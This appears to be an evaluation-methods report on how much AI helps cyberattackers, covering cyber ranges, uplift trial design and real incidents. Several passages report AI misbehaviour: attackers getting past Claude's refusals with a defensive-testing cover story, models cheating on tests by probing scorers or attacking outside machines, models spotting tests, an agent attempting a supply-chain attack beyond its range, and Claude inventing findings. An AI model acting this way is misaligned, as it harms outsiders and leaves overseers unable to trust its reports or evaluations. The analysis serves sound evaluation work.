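By the report's timeline, this took just under 69 minutes, although its summary says less than an hour. The attacker first used the stolen keys almost 63 minutes in and finished copying less than six minutes later. The part of that final period that included the database took less than two minutes.

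Clark infers from the recorded commands that the agent was choosing its steps as it went. The commands include a planning note and an unsupported guess about what the database contained. Alger (2026) writes that AI drove the whole attack, but Clark claims this only for the steps after entry. Nobody outside knows what happened during the long pause. If a person spent it deciding what to do next, a faster agent would hardly have shortened the attack. Doubling the agent's speed in the last six minutes would have saved three minutes out of 69.

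Clark thinks AI has changed the cost of such attacks rather than what attackers can do. An attacker used to need a program written for each kind of target, whereas an agent can work out the steps during the attack for the price of the computing. That is plausible, but he doesn't compare the agent with a skilled person or give the cost of either. He also doesn't name a victim or report any loss. The speed of the theft doesn't show how much harm it did, because the database could have held customer records worth millions or worthless test data.

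### Speed, intensity and control

For a state unit, cutting the power on a chosen day is harder than copying a database. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) argues that a cyber operation that gains speed, intensity (the severity of its effect) or control tends to lose some of the other two. His evidence comes from the conflict between Russia and Ukraine.

The trade-off arises because attackers have to secretly turn the victim's own systems against it. If they hurry, they learn less about those systems, so the effect is likely to be smaller or less predictable. A severe effect requires deeper access, which takes longer and gives defenders more chances to notice. Percepticon, a German podcast that interviewed Maschmeyer, cites blackouts as an example of severe attacks that are extremely slow to prepare and vulnerable to countermeasures. NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine, was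 severe but badly controlled, and it spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that Maschmeyer's low opinion of cyber operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, accepts that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but replies that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent, because they always depend on secrecy.

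AI loosens this trade-off only if it lets an attacker improve in one respect without getting worse in the others. The cases from 2026 mostly show gains in speed. At the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, the agent took over a server within seconds, but its methods interfered with each other, so it seems to have gained speed but lost some control. The agent in Sysdig's case was fast with no obvious loss of control, but copying one database is not a severe effect.

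Ransomware groups can tolerate poor control because they can move on to another firm, so extra speed has almost no downside for them. The state unit has only one target. Suppose it needs 24 months to prepare a blackout: 6 to write its tools, 10 to learn how the electricity company works and 8 to test on real equipment. An AI tool that wrote all the code instantly would cut this to 18 months. If the AI also halved the time needed to learn about the company, the unit would be ready in 13. Testing would take up 8 of those 13 months, and AI can't easily shorten it because it relies on physical equipment.

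An evaluator could test whether AI eases the trade-off between speed and control by giving teams with and without AI the same target, intended effect and limit on unintended damage, then comparing how long they take. If the AI team finishes sooner only by causing more unintended damage, AI has not eased the trade-off.

### Do more intrusions bring in more money?

Chainalysis traces ransom payments through public records of cryptocurrency transactions. It traced about $820 million in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that payments fell that year even though claimed attacks rose by 50%.

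The 8% decline may not be real, because it compares a revised figure for 2024 with a first count for 2025. Chainalysis first counted $813 million for 2024 and raised this to $892 million as it identified more payments. Between the two first counts, payments rose by 1%. Either way, the total paid was roughly the same while the number of claimed attacks rose by 50%.

According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, the share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8%. If all these figures describe the same attacks, the number of payments fell by about a third and the average payment rose by about half. The median payment rose much more, from $12,738 to $59,556. Chainalysis suggests criminals may be getting larger payments by analysing stolen data to make sharper threats. AI is well suited to this work, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

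In other years, attacks and payments have risen together. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, counts ransomware incidents that financial institutions report. Its figures imply that incidents rose by 25% from 2022 to 2023, while payments rose by 77% to about $1.1 billion. An evaluator therefore can't assume that each attack brings in a fixed amount of money.

Estimates of how many victims pay also differ widely. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) cites research by the security company Proofpoint, and Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports the company's own survey. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) collects figures from Verizon and from GuidePoint, which negotiates for victims. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* reports Coveware's overall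 payment rate for that quarter. The rate has since fallen further. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) covers victims whose decision became public.

| Who counted | Victims included | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | Extorted organisations worldwide | 54% |
| Sophos | Victims whose data the attackers encrypted | 48% |
| Verizon | Ransomware victims in its 2026 breach data | 31% |
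| Chainalysis | Claimed attacks in 2025 | 28% |
| Coveware | Its own cases, third quarter of 2025 | 23% |
| GuidePoint | Its negotiations, third quarter of 2026 | Under 21% |
| Coveware | Its cases of data theft alone, second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| Ransomnews, cited by DCOD | Publicly known decisions, January–August 2026 | Just under 9% |

These rates differ mostly because they cover different victims. A firm that can't open its files has more reason to pay than one whose files were only copied. Firms that pay usually prefer to keep it quiet, which lowers the share of payments among publicly known decisions. An evaluator who multiplied the number of intrusions by 54% instead of 9% would predict six times as many payments.

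A group called CL0P provides the clearest evidence that more victims need not mean much more money. It repeatedly bought or found a zero-day in widely used business software, copied data from as many organisations as possible and demanded money from each. Coveware estimated what share of them paid, using only the cases it handled. The last column applies Coveware's rates to all the affected organisations.

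| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, March 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, later in 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | – |

The MOVEit campaign affected about 20 times as many organisations as the GoAnywhere campaign a few months earlier but led to only two or three times as many payments. One explanation is that many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what CL0P had taken. An explanation for the Cleo campaign is that the stolen data was not very sensitive. Neither fits CL0P's 2025 campaign against Oracle's business software, in which payments were among the lowest of any CL0P campaign even though the data was often sensitive and victims generally couldn't tell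 what they had lost. Coveware thinks organisations have learned that paying doesn't stop criminals from keeping or leaking the data. It expects attackers to return to encryption, which puts more pressure on victims.

The price of access also suggests that break-ins don't limit these groups' income. Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) reports that the average price of access to a victim fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Even if only one purchase in 20 led to a ransom, a group would spend less than $9,000 on access for each payment, about 15% of the 2025 median ransom. An AI tool that made access free would save the group that 15%, whereas one that doubled the share of victims who pay would double its income.

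Attackers' income is a poor measure of the harm they do. Victims who refuse to pay still have to restore their systems, and Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion. That is about three times the total ransom payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. Lower payment rates may eventually discourage attackers, but until then more intrusions can do more harm even if attackers earn no more from them.

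### Measuring the damage stage

Three measures connect what an AI tool does after entry to the harm that follows:

- *Intrusions per operator*: the number of victims entered in a given period, divided by everyone who works on the attacks, including negotiators and money launderers.
- *Share of accesses that end in a loss*: the percentage of victims entered who lose money, data or working time, whether or not they pay.
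- *Loss per intrusion*: the victims' total losses divided by all intrusions, including those that cause no loss.

Multiplying the first measure by the third gives the harm per operator. The second measure shows whether that harm comes from many victims or a few. CSIS describes one person who used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 while directing every stage. Nine agencies is a lot for one operator, but we can't tell how much AI helped without knowing how many the same person could have entered without it.

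Measuring loss per intrusion requires a large sample because a few cases can dominate the result. In Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026, the median ransom payment was $150,000, but the average was $1.88 million, mainly because of a handful of very large payments, many from law firms. Evaluators should also decide in advance how long after an intrusion to wait for a loss, since an attacker may sell access and the buyer may not use it for months.

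Evaluators can test some of the non-technical work without breaking into anything. They could give teams with and without AI the same set of fictional company files, ask each team to pick the ten whose release would cost the company most, and have lawyers or insurers score the choices. Professional negotiators could play the victim in practice negotiations. For attacks on industrial equipment, engineers from a similar plant could judge whether a team understands the process.

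### Why administrator rights are a poor substitute

Many tests count an attack as successful once the attacker has administrator rights, because this is easy to check. A group that wants to encrypt a whole Windows network often needs those rights, but gaining them doesn't cause a loss by itself. The PaperCut attacker took over the domains of 12 organisations, and nobody has reported what those organisations lost.

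Attackers can also do harm without them. The group behind many of the law-firm payments phoned employees while posing as IT support, and sometimes walked into the office and copied files from a workstation. In CL0P's campaigns, the whole attack often took place outside the victim's network.

The table compares two hypothetical AI tools, each used by the same four criminals over a year. The first speeds up break-ins and movement through networks. The second helps the criminals judge stolen data and negotiate.

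| | No AI tool | Faster break-ins | Better use of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions per operator | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Total intrusions | 80 | 240 | 80 |
| Intrusions that reach administrator rights | 40 (50%) | 160 (67%) | 40 (50%) |
| Intrusions that end in a loss | 20 (25%) | 36 (15%) | 32 (40%) |
| Loss per intrusion | $100,000 | $45,000 | $160,000 |
| Total loss | $8 million | $10.8 million | $12.8 million |

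With the first tool, the criminals gain administrator rights four times as often, but total losses rise by only 35% because they don't have time to use all their new access. The second tool raises losses by 60% without any extra intrusions. An evaluator who counted only how often the criminals gained administrator rights would conclude that the first tool is very dangerous and that the second doesn't help them.

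## Testing the whole attack: simulated networks and trials with people

An AI tool that speeds up break-ins can give criminals more access than they have time to use, and a test of a single stage can't detect that. Evaluators can test the whole attack on a *cyber range*, a simulated network for testing attacks or defences. They can have an AI model attack it alone, or ask people to attack it with and without AI. By July 2026, at least three models had taken over a range that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There is much less evidence on how much AI helps people do the same.

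### Why stage scores can't be multiplied

Suppose an AI tool succeeds at each of four attack stages at half of all firms. Multiplying the four success rates gives an overall rate of about 6%, but that is correct only if success at one stage is unrelated to success at the others. If the same half of firms have weak defences at every stage, the tool completes the attack at 50% of firms. If every firm can stop the tool at one stage or more, it never completes the attack. The four rates are therefore consistent with any overall rate from 0% to 50%.

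Multiplication does work with conditional rates:

*P*(whole attack) = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2, given stage 1) × *P*(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

Each rate then has to come from attackers who have been through the earlier stages, with any alarms they set off and mistaken beliefs they formed. But most stage tests start from a clean position that the evaluator has prepared.

Errors carry over from one stage to the next. In a trial on a university network, described below, an AI agent reported a successful login with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. That would be one wrong answer in a test of logins, but in a full attack, everything the agent then tried through that login would fail too.

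An agent that completes each step 95% of the time would finish a 32-step attack 19% of the time. If it noticed every failure and could retry each failed step once, it would finish 92% of the time. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading AI systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in long workflows.

Attackers can also use one skill to make up for the lack of another. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, produced no full exploit in a test with 41 tasks, while leading US models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 still completed a network attack in one of ten attempts on AISI's range, evidently without exploits of that kind. Multiplying its scores for each stage would have put its chance of doing so at zero.

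A single success can open several routes. If the group in the wholesaler's network finds an administrator's password in a file, it may no longer need an exploit or a way around the antivirus software. If three independent routes lead to the domain administrator's account and each works 30% of the time, the group reaches the account 66% of the time, but a test of any one route would show a success rate of only 30%.

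Stage scores can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports tests of OpenAI's model on separate skills. Astra succeeded 100% of the time in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% of the time in evasion. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated 52% success rate for a whole attack, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

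### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test choosing a target or getting in. The range also ends before any theft or extortion.

The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during development. The last column shows how uncertain a rate from ten runs is.

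| Model | Runs completed | Average steps | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not given | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Not given | 0.3–45% |

The doubling from three completed runs to six is weak evidence that one version of the model is better than the other, because a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time if both were equally good. Better evidence comes from AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version never completed it, while the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

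The earlier failure on Cooling Tower also shows that a range's name is a poor guide to what it has tested. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial ones, so AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The newest result is Kimi K3's, from a joint test in July by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). AISI's *Blog* had announced no later score on either range as of 26 October. Kimi K3 matters more than one success in ten suggests, because Moonshot has since published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can now run the model, and Moonshot can't withdraw it.

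The figure of 20 hours for a human expert is an estimate. AISI hasn't published a completion rate for experts on the range, so we don't know whether a professional would do better or worse than three runs in ten.

### Where runs stop

Two models can complete the same average number of steps and still have very different results. A model that completes all 32 steps in five runs and none in the other five averages 16, as does a model that stops after step 16 every time. The first model could already take over a network like this one, while the second has never done so.

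The figures for Mythos Preview's earlier checkpoint show such a split. Three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average, barely further than Opus 4.6 got. The new model's advantage came mostly from the three runs that got past some obstacle and finished, and an evaluator would want to know what the model did differently in those runs.

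GLM-5.2, an openly available model, showed the opposite pattern. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, but then stalled. AISI points out that one can't tell from the record of steps whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

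An evaluator can find out by changing one thing and running the test again.

| Change | What it suggests if the model now gets further |
|---|---|
| Raise the budget | The model had run out of time |
| Hint at where to look | It could carry out the step but didn't spot the opening |
| Complete the step for it | It lacked the skill for that step |
| Give it a tidy summary of what it has found | It had lost track of its own work |

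Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used hints in this way on four vulnerabilities that professional testers had found and an AI agent had missed. They gave the agent five levels of help, with up to two hours at each level. With the most detailed hints, the agent found at least three of the four vulnerabilities. With the two vaguest kinds, it succeeded in at most one of eight attempts. They conclude that the agent's main weakness was recognising promising openings rather than exploiting them. They ran each combination of vulnerability and hint level only once, so the details could easily change on a repeat.

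A lone novice whose tool stalls at step 11 is stuck, but a ransomware group can have a member do step 12 by hand and then let the tool continue. An evaluator concerned with such groups should therefore also measure how far the model gets when an expert may step in once or twice.

### How the budget changes the result

Models read and write text in *tokens*, pieces about as long as a short word. Limiting a model's tokens is much like giving a person a time limit. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges. In one set of shorter tests, it set the limit at 2.5 million per task so that it could compare models over time.

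The limit can determine the result. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks in the shorter tests. The sixth appeared too hard for it until AISI removed the limit, after which the model solved that task on every attempt too.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how scores rise with the token budget. Of the five models tested on The Last Ones, three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it couldn't do the next steps at all. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but near the top of the range.

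McFadyen and colleagues count a model as having "levelled off" if a tenfold increase in budget would add less than one percentage point at the rate of gain seen in the last doubling. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in one run during that doubling would put the projected gain above this threshold, so a model that has levelled off gained no steps in any run between 50 and 100 million tokens. It might still get past a hard step after 500 million.

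AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An expert's 20 hours would cost about $1,200 at $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues use for professional testers. If a model completed three runs in ten at $85 each, each successful attack would cost about $280 on average. V4-Pro is the cheapest of the three models but got less far than Sonnet 4.5, so it isn't necessarily the best value.

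McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at every budget, not just one, to show what different attackers could do, from a novice with $20 to a state. They also found that newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can increasingly understate progress.

### What an undefended range can show

AISI says its ranges are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders, often lack ordinary security software, and don't penalize a model for setting off alerts. AISI concludes from its results on Mythos Preview that the model could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access. AISI "cannot say for sure" how the model would do against a well-defended network.

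That claim is narrower than "AI can take over company networks", but it still applies to many potential victims, such as the wholesaler, whose network is much more like the range than like a bank's network.

The missing defenders matter more for decisions about the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two ways for a model to reach the company's highest level of cyber risk, one of which is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against "hardened targets". No score on The Last Ones could settle whether a model meets that condition. AISI is building ranges with monitoring and live incident response, partly because the best models now do so well on undefended ranges that the results can't distinguish between them. Tests with defenders also have to measure detection and containment, as described earlier.

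### AI agents and professionals on a real network

Lin and colleagues used a real network to avoid the artificiality of a range. With permission, ten professional testers and several AI agents searched for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work. The team scored every valid finding on its technical difficulty and how dangerous it was.

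The best-known result is for ARTEMIS, the team's own *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools, notes and instructions). ARTEMIS ran several copies of a model at once and checked their findings. The table shows some of the 15 testers that scored any points.

| Tester | Rank | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 111.4 | About $60 |
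| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 | 38.6 | Not given |
| Weakest professional | 13 | 3 | 25.4 | About $60 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 4 | 19.4 | Not given |

According to the paper's summary, ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and some versions cost $18 an hour. Both claims are true, but the version that placed second cost about as much as a human professional, and the $18-an-hour version placed in the middle.

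The agents could follow up many leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But the agents also reported more false findings. The better ARTEMIS version's reports were valid 82% of the time and the cheaper version's 55%, while most professionals submitted no invalid reports. Four in five professionals got into a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page that ARTEMIS struggled to operate. However, ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to open its page.

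The professionals' results varied widely. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, most of which only one or two people reported. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored twice as high as the weakest professional but less than half as high as the best, so a study with only one expert as its baseline could have reported either result.

This network had real users and security measures, but the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would otherwise have blocked. Ten hours is also short for work that usually takes one to two weeks, and Lin and colleagues say the sample is too small for statistical tests. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

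AISI ran a smaller test of this kind on its own research platform in 2026. One model found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI estimates that the tokens cost under £150 and thinks a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. Nobody had planted it, so the model can't have found the answer in its training data or online.

### How to run a trial with people

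Measuring uplift requires a randomised trial of people working with and without the AI tool. Tests on a cyber range instead measure what a model can do by itself, and Lin and colleagues compared models with people.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) offers a useful design. It compared novices who had AI models with novices who didn't, and compared both groups with experts and with the models alone. A cyber trial would also need a group of experts with AI, because a ransomware group already has experienced members.

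| Group | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Novices with internet and ordinary hacking tools | The baseline for a beginner |
| Novices with the same, plus AI | Whether AI makes a beginner capable |
| Experts with internet and ordinary hacking tools | The baseline for a criminal group |
| Experts with the same, plus AI | Whether AI makes skilled people faster |
| AI alone | Whether the person adds anything |

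Evaluators should report results for novices and experts separately, because an average can hide opposite effects. If AI raises the novices' success rate from 10% to 30% and lowers the experts' from 60% to 50%, the average across equal-sized groups rises by only five percentage points.

All participants should face the same unfamiliar network, with the same time limit and the same reward for success. Those with AI need to practise with it beforehand, or the trial will measure how well people use a tool that is new to them. The group without AI should spend as long practising with their ordinary tools. Evaluators should also count everyone assigned to the AI group in its results, even people who hardly used the AI, because leaving them out would make the groups differ in more than their access to AI.

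The trial should record how far each person gets, but comparing the groups stage by stage is harder than it looks. In this invented example, each group has 62 people.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the file server | 20 | 40 |
| Become domain administrator | 10 | 16 |
| Share of those at the file server who become administrator | 50% | 40% |
| Share of the whole group who become administrator | 16% | 26% |

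The third row compares the people who reached the file server, and those two sets are not comparable, even though the original groups were. Many of the 40 who got there with AI would never have done so without it, and these are probably the weaker participants. This could be why AI seems to make people worse at the last stage. The last row is a fair comparison. To isolate the last stage, the evaluator would have to run a second trial in which everybody starts at the file server.

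The biology study also tracked when AI helped during a task, when it stopped helping and when it made novices do worse. Its team sorted the ways people worked with the AI into 28 behaviours, including deferring to it and working independently. In a cyber trial, similar records could show whether novices failed because the AI's advice was wrong or because they couldn't carry it out.

### How many people a trial needs

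A trial that is too small can easily miss a large effect. Let *p*₀ be the success rate without AI, *p*₁ the rate with it and *p̄* the average of the two. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if AI makes no difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For a rise from 10% to 30%, *p̄* is 20%, and the formula gives 61.6, so each group needs 62 people.

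| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 40% | 60% | 97 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 1% | 3% | About 770 |

Success triples in both the second and last rows, but a trial of the rarer outcome needs more than twelve times as many people. A task that almost no novice can complete is therefore a poor test, even if it is the one that worries policymakers most.

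With 31 people per group instead of 62, the trial would fail to detect a real rise from 10% to 30% about half the time. A result of "no significant uplift" from such a trial is nearly uninformative, and evaluators should publish the range of effects that the result doesn't rule out.

Paying 248 people (four groups of 62) the $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid each professional would cost almost $500,000, not including the cost of building a network, though novices would accept less.

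A trial may need fewer people if it counts the steps each person completes instead of counting complete attacks. If people's results vary with a standard deviation of six steps and AI adds four steps on average, 36 people per group are enough to detect the difference. The drawback is that some steps help an attacker more than others. For example, four extra steps of looking around the network help less than the one step that yields an administrator's password.

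### Trials so far

*CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early cyber trial that Meta ran with 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of whom had experience in offensive security. They first worked on a hacking challenge with internet access but no AI, then on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both internet access and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Neither novices nor experts improved by a statistically significant amount.

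That result is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far stronger. It is also hard to interpret, because everyone used the AI second. Practice on the first challenge could have raised the later scores, while tiredness or a harder second challenge could have lowered them. Randomising the order would have only partly solved this, since people who start with AI may learn from it and do better afterwards without it.

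*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) suggests that people learn while working with a language model on defensive tasks. Participants improved significantly at recognising intrusions in network data and said they had learned a lot. The study supports the general idea that AI can help people do security work beyond their training, but recognising an intrusion in a table of data is very different from carrying one out in a live network. A trial of attackers would need its own participants and its own network, and using separate groups would prevent learning from affecting the comparison.

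### What goes wrong in these tests

A poor scaffold can hide much of what a model can do. In the university trial, GPT-5 scored 19.4 with one scaffold, 38.6 with another and 53.2 with ARTEMIS. With the same model on the short challenges in CyBench, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and the weakest of the three scaffolds solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attributed that gap to chance. An evaluator who compared the scaffolds only on short challenges would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered. It's safer to give a separate team time to improve the set-up on a practice network, then test the result on a network that neither the team nor the model has seen.

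An agent's refusal to do a task can be mistaken for inability. Two agents in the university trial, Claude Code and MAPTA, declined the task and scored zero. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models but had no refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Evaluators should count refusals separately from failures and state which safeguards were on.

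Whether to switch off a model's safeguards depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A test with safeguards on shows what a customer of the developer could do, provided that the evaluator tries to get round them as an attacker would. Switching them off shows what the model could do for someone who had removed them, and removing them is easy when the model's weights are public. Readers can't interpret a score without knowing whether the safeguards were on.

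AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests by searching the internet for solutions, probing the scoring software or attacking machines outside the task. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

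GPT-5.4's attempts to cheat could have raised its success rate by up to 14 percentage points if all of them had worked and gone unnoticed. AISI reviews its records by hand and believes that no successful cheating has affected its published scores. Asking the models about their behavior can't replace this review, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

Tests can also underestimate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed before release. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high score that has been checked for cheating.

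Some tests have become too easy for the best models. When the limit of 2.5 million tokens is removed, these models solve nearly all of AISI's shorter tasks, so the set can no longer measure how capable they are. Irregular's network attack challenges have the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded 94% of the time, so Astra could improve on that by at most six percentage points. Scores this high still show that a model has the skill, but not how much better it is than another model or how well either would do on harder tasks.

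A range must also contain the attack. During a routine exercise in 2026, AISI ran seven models on an existing range and a new one, for a total of 122 runs. It found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. It later investigated why one of them, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. An agent that leaves the simulated network can endanger outsiders, and it is no longer doing the task the evaluator meant to score.

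## Checking test results against observed attacks

Evaluators can check test results against reports of real attacks. If an AI tool scores well at one stage in tests, attackers who use it should get further at that stage, and the kinds of mistakes it makes in tests should also appear in their attacks. But incident reports have limitations too, because investigators see only part of an attack, infer some of the rest, and often sell related products or services. In most of the misuse that Anthropic has catalogued, attackers used AI for preparation. In a few notable attacks from 2025 and 2026, AI also did much of the work inside the victims' networks.

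### Who can see what

| Who investigates | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the AI model | What the attacker asked and how the model replied | Work done by hand or with other models, the victim's losses |
| A company that responds to break-ins | The victim's machines and records | Whether a person or an AI chose each command |
| Researchers who find an attacker's server | Programs, notes and target lists | Attackers who secure their servers |
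| The victim | Its own losses | The attacker's other targets |

We know so much about the PaperCut and FortiGate campaigns largely because the attackers left servers open to the internet. Careful attackers rarely make that mistake, so reports overrepresent careless ones. Suppose 80 of 100 AI-assisted attacks are noisy and 20 are quiet, and investigators discover half of the noisy ones but only a tenth of the quiet ones. They will report 40 noisy attacks and 2 quiet ones, and readers will think 95% of AI-assisted attacks are noisy.

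Some attacks never appear in any report. When criminals run an openly available model on their own computers, its developer cannot see what they do with it, and nobody investigates spying that goes undetected.

It helps to sort a report's claims into the investigators' observations, inferences and interpretations. It also helps to count observers instead of reports. For example, OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, is based on Google's report, so it doesn't independently confirm Google's findings on AI agents.

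### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

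The human attackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. They told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote and used exploits, tried stolen passwords on other systems, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The humans decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to attacking, whether to use the stolen passwords, and which data to take.

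Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, based on the pace of the attack, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. Its report also gives the time that Claude and the operators spent on two parts of the campaign, which allows a rough check of the estimate.

| Part of the attack | Claude | People | Claude's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
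| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 86–99% |

The AI's share is at least as high as Anthropic says if measured by time, but it would be far lower if measured by decisions to go ahead, because people made the most important ones. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that Anthropic's full report applies the 80-90% figure to tactical operations, while its website applies it to the whole campaign, which might include choosing targets and building the software. The figure has no baseline under either definition, so it doesn't measure uplift.

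If "a handful" means three to six, the group got into 10–20% of its targets. That may understate what the group could have done, because Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them and probably interrupted some of the attacks.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent in Lin and colleagues' university trial had the same weakness, so the test matched the real attack in this respect.

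### The sceptics

PC Gamer reports two objections. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and asked why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and nonsense. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise said that AI speeds things up for a "tiny fraction" of attackers and probably lowers their labour costs, but doesn't meaningfully change the threat. He added that hype is good for business.

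Tentler's request is reasonable, because Anthropic's report includes no logs or victims' names and outsiders can't verify the 80–90% figure. But in his question he treats that figure as a success rate, when it is the share of the work the AI did. An AI can do nine-tenths of the work and still fail at most of its targets, which seems to be what happened here.

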